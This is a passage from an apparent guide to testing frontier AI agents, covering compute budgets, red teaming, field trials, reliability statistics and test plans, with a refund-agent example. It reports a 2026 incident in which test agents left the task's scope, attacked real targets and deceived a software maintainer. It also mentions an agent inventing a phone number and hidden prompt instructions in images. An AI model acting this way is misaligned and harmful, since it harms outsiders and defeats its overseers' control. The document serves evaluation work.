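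Even a well-prompted model may fail because it runs out of computing budget. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use on a task, and an agent that reaches the cap scores zero, the same as one that had no idea how to do the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tests.

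The method was deliberately simple. Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, or a partial score in the medical benchmark. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition.

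The result is a curve of performance against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, gives several examples:

- Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%.
- About 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite fell only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more.
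- No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A token cap lowers measured performance most on long tasks, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. The cap therefore distorts the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most advanced models on the cybersecurity suite, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A government that used the small-budget figures would have underestimated both the level of risk and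 how fast it was growing.

Extra compute doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

In the feedback condition, the model is told which of its attempts succeeded. This is realistic for cyberattacks, because a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but not for a doctor asking about a patient, who has no answer key. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback mattered most on a software benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A score obtained with feedback on that exam may therefore be too high for somebody who cannot check the answers, even though the curve as a whole gives a lower bound for somebody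 who can.

The problem of small budgets is fairly new. Until late 2025, larger budgets seemed to bring little benefit in cybersecurity tests, but by March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular had found that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical test settings allowed. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving beyond the most compute they used on any one task in training. If so, even the developer may never have seen the model at its best, and would have to pay for very long runs to see that.

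The shop sets the refund agent's token budget, so it can test the agent with the budget customers will get. But it doesn't control the budget of attackers, who could have another AI write and refine messages all night. A red team that stopped after 50 attempts would have found only a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

### Red teaming and its price

AISI's expert red teams have used two approaches. In scenario-based probing, they check whether a model will help with defined steps, for example those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with an aim such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model can get towards it. Goal-based probing suits the refund agent well, because a tester told only to get money out of the shop may try something that no list of scenarios contains, such as persuading the agent that an order for one kettle was an order for two.

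Expert red teamers are expensive and cannot repeat a test thousands of times. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an early account, describes more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts over six months, all on one area of risk. According to AISI, red teams usually cover fewer areas than automated tests and try each scenario only once. Language models are inconsistent, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again. A cheap remedy is to have a program replay the experts' best attempts several hundred times with different wording.

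In 2024, AISI planned to run automated tests first and reserve more labour-intensive work for models that seemed to need it. A worrying or surprising result would trigger a second tier, with one to two weeks of manual work, and a third tier could add full expert red teaming and human studies lasting several weeks. Because test results are lower bounds, as the previous section explained, the automated tests may underestimate a model, in which case nobody would order the better tests. AISI listed this as an open question. An organisation using tiers can protect itself by also running the later tiers on a few models that passed the first.

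### What a system tends to do

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, and vice versa. An obedient model may help a criminal, while another may break a rule because it is trying to be helpful. Propensity tests look for misalignment, which a capability test can miss.

More of a capability generally helps, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so the best choice needs a degree of caution somewhere in between. They model the chance of success on a task as

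P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first σ term is small when the tendency is too weak and the second is small when it is too strong. The parameter a controls how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1.

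Suppose θ measures the refund agent's generosity, and a certain kind of claim suits agents with θ from −1 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the method sets a to about 2.72 for a range this wide. An agent at θ = 0 then decides correctly every time, one at 1 about 57% of the time, and one at 2 7% of the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated θ from their answers. The estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. The evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions, which the researchers made easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers, and another language model set the limits for each question. These conditions are quite different from serving customers who have real money at stake.

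They also criticise the usual way of measuring propensities, averaging behaviour over a collection of prompts. An agent that is too generous to polite customers and too harsh on angry ones could score as perfectly balanced. Many tests use hypothetical questions about what a model would do, but its answers may not match its actions. Other tests do not separate tendency from ability. An agent that rejects a valid claim may be suspicious by habit or may have misread the delivery date. Including some claims with no difficult facts would help the shop tell these apart.

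Most of the effort goes into building varied, believable situations. A narrow set can give false reassurance. GPT-5 failed in only one of AISI's environments, so tests without that environment would have missed the failures.

### Studies with people, field trials and staged release

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system with similar people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Its strength is that it measures what people achieve, so the results reflect their misunderstandings and the good advice they ignore. AISI uses such studies to decide what level of capability should cause concern, then uses cheaper automated tests to track capability against that level. The studies are slow and need careful design, so nobody can run them for every risk. When the subject is a weapon, evaluators also have to find a harmless task similar enough to stand in for the harmful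 one.

A bottleneck assessment reduces the work by testing for a single obstacle. For example, if experts think that novices cannot make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, the assessment examines whether a model can get novices through laboratory procedures. If the model fails to help them, this suggests that the obstacle remains, provided that the experts chose the right one. A threat simulation avoids that assumption. Novices attempt a harmless version of a long sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success. Frontier Model Forum considers this more direct evidence, but more resource-intensive to obtain. The results of both tests apply to the people who took part, and one determined person with six months may get more out of a model than fifty students with an afternoon.

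A field trial puts the system in front of its real users for a limited time. The refund agent could spend a month proposing refunds that staff approve or change before any money moves. The shop would learn about requests its testers never imagined, and each correction by staff would be a labelled error. Staff who have accepted 400 good proposals may approve the next one without reading it, so the approvals need checking too, by inserting a few deliberately wrong proposals. The trial would take a month of staff time, and results from a quiet February would still be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in the week after Christmas. The trial would also attract few fraudsters, since they wouldn't yet know that the agent existed.

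In a staged release, the agent acts without approval, but only in a small share of conversations. At 1%, it would handle 10,000 a month. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen about once a month, which limits the damage but makes the fault easy to miss. The shop has to decide beforehand what would make it stop the release, and be able to do so quickly. The release also tests the monitoring. If nobody checks for valid claims that went unpaid, a lack of reports doesn't show that there were none. A good early reception isn't enough either, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

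Staged release is a poor way to discover harms that the shop can't undo. The shop can recover from a wrong £30 refund, but if the agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, stopping the release won't help that customer. The shop should look for that failure in simulation, with invented customers.

### Looking inside the model

All these methods assess a system by what it does. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also examine how it arrives at an answer. They often train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the internal patterns that accompany a certain kind of behaviour, such as knowingly giving a false answer. They then check whether these patterns appear when the model's outputs look harmless.

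Evaluators can use a positive finding to decide where to aim their other tests, but it doesn't by itself prove that the pattern causes the behaviour. To show that, they would have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too. A negative finding is inconclusive, like a failed red-team attack, because the model may represent the same thing in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect. The work needs specialists and access that model providers seldom give to customers, so the shop would have to rely on the provider's account. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members do have this access, says only that future advances in these methods hold promise for improving capability assessments.

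### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a newer type of test, between a simulated task and a field trial. Evaluators give an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and study closely how it performs. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

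In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test whether an agent can write code, but this trial also required the agent to produce a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The whole job cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

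One success was enough to show that agents could now do this. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they published, because spammers might soon submit apps in bulk. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass mark would have hidden.

A single run of an open-world evaluation cannot establish how reliable an agent is or which of two agents is better, because the same agent may perform quite differently the next time. Experts have to judge the result, and every intervention makes it harder to decide how much of the work was the agent's. Repeating the task a year later won't give a clean comparison, because instructions for it may be online by then. The method can also be expensive. A similar project, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and propose open-world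 evaluations as a supplement to benchmarks.

### Programmes that mix types

Some official schemes require more evidence than any one type of test can easily provide. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) has three levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. For the refund agent, model testing could show that it can state the policy correctly, red teaming that skilled people struggle to make it break the policy, and field testing that ordinary customers get the right refunds. A failure at one level would still matter even if the results at the others were good.

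According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is internally valid if its result reflects what the evaluators set out to measure rather than a fault in the test. It is externally valid if the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducible if others can repeat the work and get the same result.

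These three requirements conflict. A fixed question set is easy to reproduce but often unlike real use. The App Store trial was as close to real conditions as a test can be, but it cannot be repeated exactly because Apple's rules, the internet and the agent's choices will be different each time. A developer who has to satisfy all three requirements will usually find it easier to run both a controlled test and a realistic one, and explain any disagreement between their results, than to design one test that meets all three.

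### When a realistic test reaches real people

Making a test realistic can also make it dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The evaluators had run 122 tests with seven models, and in ten runs they found 19 actions outside the task's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to try to get it approved. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

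AISI had given the agents open internet access, so they had not broken out of a sandbox. The access was meant to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice and follow from the problem of lower bounds, since an agent without internet access, or one whose filters block half its attempts, will seem less capable than it is.

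AISI identified several other causes. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This is only part of the explanation, since some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. General security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began. AISI had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

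One real case is enough to prove that the behaviour is possible, but ten runs in 122 does not establish how often such models misbehave. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. AISI also could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. It later used a simulation to study the behaviour without involving outsiders. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models.

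AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Under the plans in the incident report, evaluators must now justify internet access each time, and extra checks should confirm that an agent can solve a task by the intended route. Containment should also hold if the agent tests its limits.

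These changes make the test less realistic, though probably not as much as removing internet access altogether would. Evaluators can let an agent download a tool from the site that supplies it without letting the agent send messages to strangers. If a restriction rules out something an attacker could do, the evaluators have to report it, because their result is again only a lower bound.

A red-team exercise on the shop's live system would be the most convincing test, but the agent might refund real orders or write to real customers about claims they never made. The shop can instead run the exact production version with the payment tool in test mode, invented customers, and a mail server that delivers only to the testers. Before the first attack, someone should try to send a message from this setup to an outside address and check that it doesn't arrive.

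## What testing says about rare and unseen failures

If the refund agent handles all 3,000 of the shop's test conversations correctly, it may still fail in live use, but the result limits how often it can plausibly be failing.

### The limit from a clean run

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. At some value of p a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and a tester who has just seen one can reasonably rule out anything higher. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives that value:

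p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 3,000 clean conversations, the limit is about 0.1%. At 1,000,000 conversations a month, up to 1,000 could still fail each month. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the shop can't tell from this test. It would need about 30,000 clean conversations to support the claim that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 ends in a wrong refund.

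When testers say they have 95% confidence in such a limit, they mean that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

The limit also applies only to the overall mix of conversations. If one in 1,000 involves an improper request, the 3,000 tests will include about three. An agent that refused all three could still pay up to 63% of such requests, by the same formula with n = 3. The shop therefore has to count its tests separately for each failure mode that matters.

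### What has to be true of the tests

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in another. If the shop's staff write the tests, they will probably write clear complaints in full sentences. A random sample from the chat records is better, but a recorded customer cannot answer the agent's questions, so the rest of the conversation has to be made up in simulation.

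The tests can just as easily fail to be independent. Suppose the staff write 30 stories and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles a given story either correctly in every wording or wrongly in every wording, the shop has run only 30 independent tests, so the limit is 9.5% rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability fits AI agents yet. That definition requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands, and fixed operating conditions. A general-purpose agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and it may reach the right result in an unsafe way. The requirements are easier to meet for the refund agent, which has a written policy and records of what customers ask, but the shop still has to decide whether a correct refund without an identity check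 counts as a failure.

The result also depends on how many failures the grader catches. If it catches only half, 3,000 conversations with no failures flagged put an upper bound of 0.2% on the true failure rate, or 2,000 failures a month. If it never detects a leaked address, the result puts no upper bound on the rate of leaks. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 causes less trouble, because staff can check the three or so false alarms by hand.

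Published tests have had serious grading problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Dropping the faulty tasks raised every model's accuracy. It also made the models' confidence look better calibrated, since an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

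The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Suppose the agent refunds an order twice in conversation 2,900, someone rewrites the prompt, and the last 100 conversations have no failures. Strictly, only those 100 tested the new version, and they put an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a fix can introduce a worse fault, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without failures. The shop could still count the earlier results if it had good reason to think the change couldn't affect them. That is plausible for a correction to the payment tool's receipt format but hard to argue for a new prompt.

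### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants ran into these limits long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini note that the usual standard for passenger aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

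*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of the software would run an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

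Getting there can still take impractically long if developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs in all, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

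Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less. They report data from a military-style command and control system in which the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

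Testing faster than real time can help. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so this didn't help them. The shop is better placed because it can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and the shop would have to do both.

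Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run says about the future. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has just run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Counting conversations instead of hours, the shop's 3,000 clean tests imply an even chance of 3,000 more without a failure, but only about a 0.3% chance of a whole month without one. A stronger conclusion requires strong prior beliefs, which need evidence too. In one of their examples, to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, someone essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

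Driverless cars made the problem more widely known. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the US were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the formula above and two others, and assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

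| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

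The last row allows a 20% chance that the test will miss a real improvement. Demonstrating a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would take proportionally less time, and 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks. But putting 10,000 unproven cars on the road exposes the public to the risk the test is supposed to measure.

Strigini still agrees with the conclusion. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list post, quotes him as saying that a developer whose only evidence is accident-free driving will need to wait a long time. He adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and focused component tests, and writing regulations that can change as experience accumulates.

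How much testing can achieve for the shop depends on the harm. The shop can feasibly test for a limit of one wrong refund in 10,000. But to show that no more than one conversation in 100 million reveals a customer's address to somebody dangerous, it would need 300 million conversations without such a leak, or 25 years of its own traffic. It would do better to stop the agent from seeing addresses that it doesn't need.

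### How consistent today's agents are

Many current agents fail often enough for a modest test to reveal it. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task in GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. On the *Consistency on GAIA* page of Princeton's public dashboard, the six highest-ranked agents score between 0.64 and 0.72 out of 1 for outcome consistency.

An average of 0.70 means between 31% and 47% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, because a task scores only 0.36 or 0.04 when its outcomes differ. Better agents are not necessarily more consistent. One agent that completed 71.5% of the work and another that completed 34.7% both scored 0.70. The weaker agent's consistency must have come largely from failing the same tasks every time.

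Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Their overall reliability score covers consistency, how well agents handle faults and reworded instructions, and how well they estimate their own chances of success. Over 24 months of releases, that score improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the GAIA benchmark.

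Most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Their performance varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. The shop therefore has reason to test many phrasings of each request as well as many payment faults.

An agent that could identify its likely failures could hand those cases to staff. After each task, the researchers asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models estimated their average success rate better than earlier ones. On the customer-service tasks, though, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating correct results from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A rule that sends low-confidence refunds to staff would therefore miss many incorrect refunds.

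Five runs can reveal common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. By the zero-failure formula, an agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time. The limit on the failure rate from 3,000 separate conversations still holds when the agent is inconsistent, because each test also samples that random variation. Running 300 conversations ten times each would be a poorer substitute, because the extra runs would add information only about those 300 customers.

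### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures can still provide information about how likely each case is to fail. An agent may refuse two improper claims in testing, although it would pay one of them once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour that query's elicitation probability.

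The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let p be the level that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the following relationship holds once n is large:

−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

This is a straight line, so the researchers measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test, fit c and d to the ten highest, and extend the line.

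Suppose the shop tries 1,000 improper claims. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, and the tenth highest is 0.01%, a level that about one claim in 100 reaches. From the tenth highest to the highest, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Each further tenfold increase in the number of claims should reduce it by another quarter.

| Number of improper claims | Chance that the agent pays the riskiest one |
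|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5% (forecast) |

With one attempt per claim, the original test would probably have found no failures. The shop learns from the forecast that a million such claims will probably include one that works about once in 20 attempts. Weaker claims also matter when there are many of them. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be close to 1 even when every individual p is small.

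Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes.

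The new method's average error across all the sample sizes was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

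Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific sentence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities a model assigns to each word. This takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per query and checked them for a key word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but they excluded substances for which one of the first 100 queries succeeded at least half the time.

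They also tested behaviour without an attacker by giving a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. These results cover answers to hypothetical questions rather than actions.

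The shop would have to run many conversations to use this method. A refund comes after several messages and tool calls, so the shop cannot calculate its probability from one sentence and would have to repeat whole conversations. Running 1,000 claims 100 times each takes 100,000 conversations, and a claim that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would usually show no successes in its 100 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. The forecast can also change a good deal with the choice of test queries, because it uses only ten values.

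### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Forecasting elicitation probabilities requires the tester to name the behaviour in advance. Good–Turing estimation can provide some information about kinds of failure that nobody has named, which ISO 21448 classes as unknown hazards. Alan Turing devised the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has applied the same reasoning to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species.

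Suppose the shop has recorded 500 failures, and 40 of them are the only one of their kind. Imagine that any one of the 500 had happened last. Its kind would have been new to the shop only if it was one of those 40, because each of the others shares its kind with another failure on record. So the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 40/500, or 8%.

If the 500 failures came from 500,000 conversations, the shop can also estimate the chance that the next conversation will produce a new kind of failure at 40/500,000, or one in 12,500. At a million conversations a month, the shop should expect to see new kinds regularly, though less often as it records more of them.

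The estimate depends on how the shop sorts its records. If staff treat every wording of a forged manager's approval as a separate kind of failure, the number of one-off failures will rise, and the estimate will rise with it. If they file everything under "wrong refund", both will fall to zero without the agent getting any better. The shop should decide on its categories before it counts. Even then, the estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain unseen or how serious they are, since a new kind might be a misspelt product name or a leaked address.

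The records also have to be a fair sample of the failures. Records drawn from complaints will under-represent overpayments, and a kind of failure that nobody notices will not affect the estimate. Checking a random sample of conversations would avoid this. A single payment outage could also cause 50 double refunds in an hour, which would make the records look more repetitive than the agent's usual failures are. Counting the outage as one event would reduce that effect.

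### Changed conditions and deliberate attackers

Both methods assume that future conversations will come from the same mix as past ones. If the shop starts selling concert tickets, customers will ask for refunds when a show is rescheduled. The old records contain no such requests, so the 8% estimate doesn't apply to them. The line fitted to improper claims about kettles doesn't apply either, because the new claims may be riskier from the start. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of queries. They suggest building tests from recent use and updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help with gradual changes but could come too late for a sudden one.

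An attacker deliberately changes the mix of messages the agent receives. For example, one message might get the agent to pay every time, but an ordinary customer would send it only once in ten million conversations. The shop could easily go a year without seeing it. A fraudster who discovers it can send it 50 times a day and sell it to others, and its past rarity then gives the shop no protection.

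The forecast can still help with one limited kind of attack, in which someone repeats the same claim. If the riskiest of a million claims works about 5% of the time, someone who knows that claim and tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of being paid at least once. The shop could limit repeated attempts. But real attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach, which the simulated attackers in the experiments did not do.

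Red teaming looks for such attacks directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search may find failures too contrived to occur in practice, or miss real ones because the testers searched in the wrong place. If the shop's red team spends two weeks writing persuasive messages, for example, it will learn little about a fraudster who hides instructions in a photograph of a broken kettle.

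## Drawing up a test plan within a budget

A test plan lists the failure modes an organisation will test for, how it will test for each, how many tests it will run and what results it will accept. Testers should write the plan before they start, because their budget won't cover every test, and because once they have seen a result it is tempting to decide that it was good enough.

Armed forces have been writing such plans for decades. The National Academies' 2023 report on the US Department of the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, describes the traditional version. The office responsible for a new system writes a master plan that sets thresholds, criteria for evaluating the results, and the points at which the results will be used to make decisions. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing then checks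 whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. A system that fails either stage goes back for more work. The National Academies conclude that this strict sequence does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining and retesting a model as conditions change.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides testing by subject: the model, its integration into a system, its integration with the people who use it, and the whole system on representative missions against realistic adversaries. The shop has already considered most of these, but it could easily overlook the people who use the agent. When staff take over a difficult case, for example, they need to see what the agent has already promised the customer.

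Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a Starter Kit to help businesses test applications built on language models. In Singapore AISI's adaptation, evaluators identify the relevant risks and decide how much testing each needs, build a realistic test environment, choose the test cases and measures, and analyse the results.

### The decision and the scope

The shop's plan should start with the decision the tests will inform. Releasing the agent in 1% of conversations needs less evidence than releasing it in all of them. At 1%, the agent would receive about ten improper requests a month. Even if it paid 5% of them, the shop would lose about one payment of up to £200 every two months. Supporting a 5% limit takes 59 clean tests, so the shop could begin a small release fairly cheaply and do the larger tests before expanding it. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms the shop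 can't undo.

Decision points can come well before customers are involved. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. The shop's plan should also name who will decide, preferably someone other than the manager who promised a launch date.

The plan then defines the operating scope in enough detail to guide the choice of tests. For example, the scope "customers asking about their own orders" does not specify whether customers can attach photographs. If they can, some tests must include photographs, and a few of those photographs should contain hidden instructions.

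### Ranking failures and choosing tests

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to assess the likelihood and impact of each risk, including what would happen if a safeguard failed. The shop has already rated severity. Before testing, it can't know how often the agent will fail, but its records show how often each failure would have a chance to occur.

The table below includes four items from the shop's list, plus misstating the refund policy and replying rudely, which staff added after reading complaints. A "low" severity failure annoys a customer but doesn't cost anyone money.

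| Failure mode | Severity | Opportunities a month | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds a dangerous product without alerting staff | Critical | 50 | Staged conversations |
| Reveals another customer's details | Critical | 1,000,000 | Component tests of the filter, and red teaming |
| Pays a claim that the policy does not allow | High | 1,000 | Simulated conversations |
| Splits a claim above £200 into smaller refunds | High | 5,000 | Component tests of the payment tool |
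| Misstates the refund policy | Medium | 300,000 | Simulated conversations |
| Replies rudely | Low | 1,000,000 | Simulated conversations |

People often rank risks by multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score, but this can rank a rare, critical failure no higher than a common, minor one. If the shop scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4, the burning kettle (4 × 1) ties with rude replies (1 × 4). The shop should plan tests for the critical items first, however rare they are, and then use frequency to help divide the rest of the budget.

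How often a situation arises also affects which type of test to use. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably include none involving dangerous products, so testers have to stage those conversations. Splitting a claim is common enough to appear in a sample, but a component test of the payment tool's limit on total refunds per claim is quicker and more conclusive.

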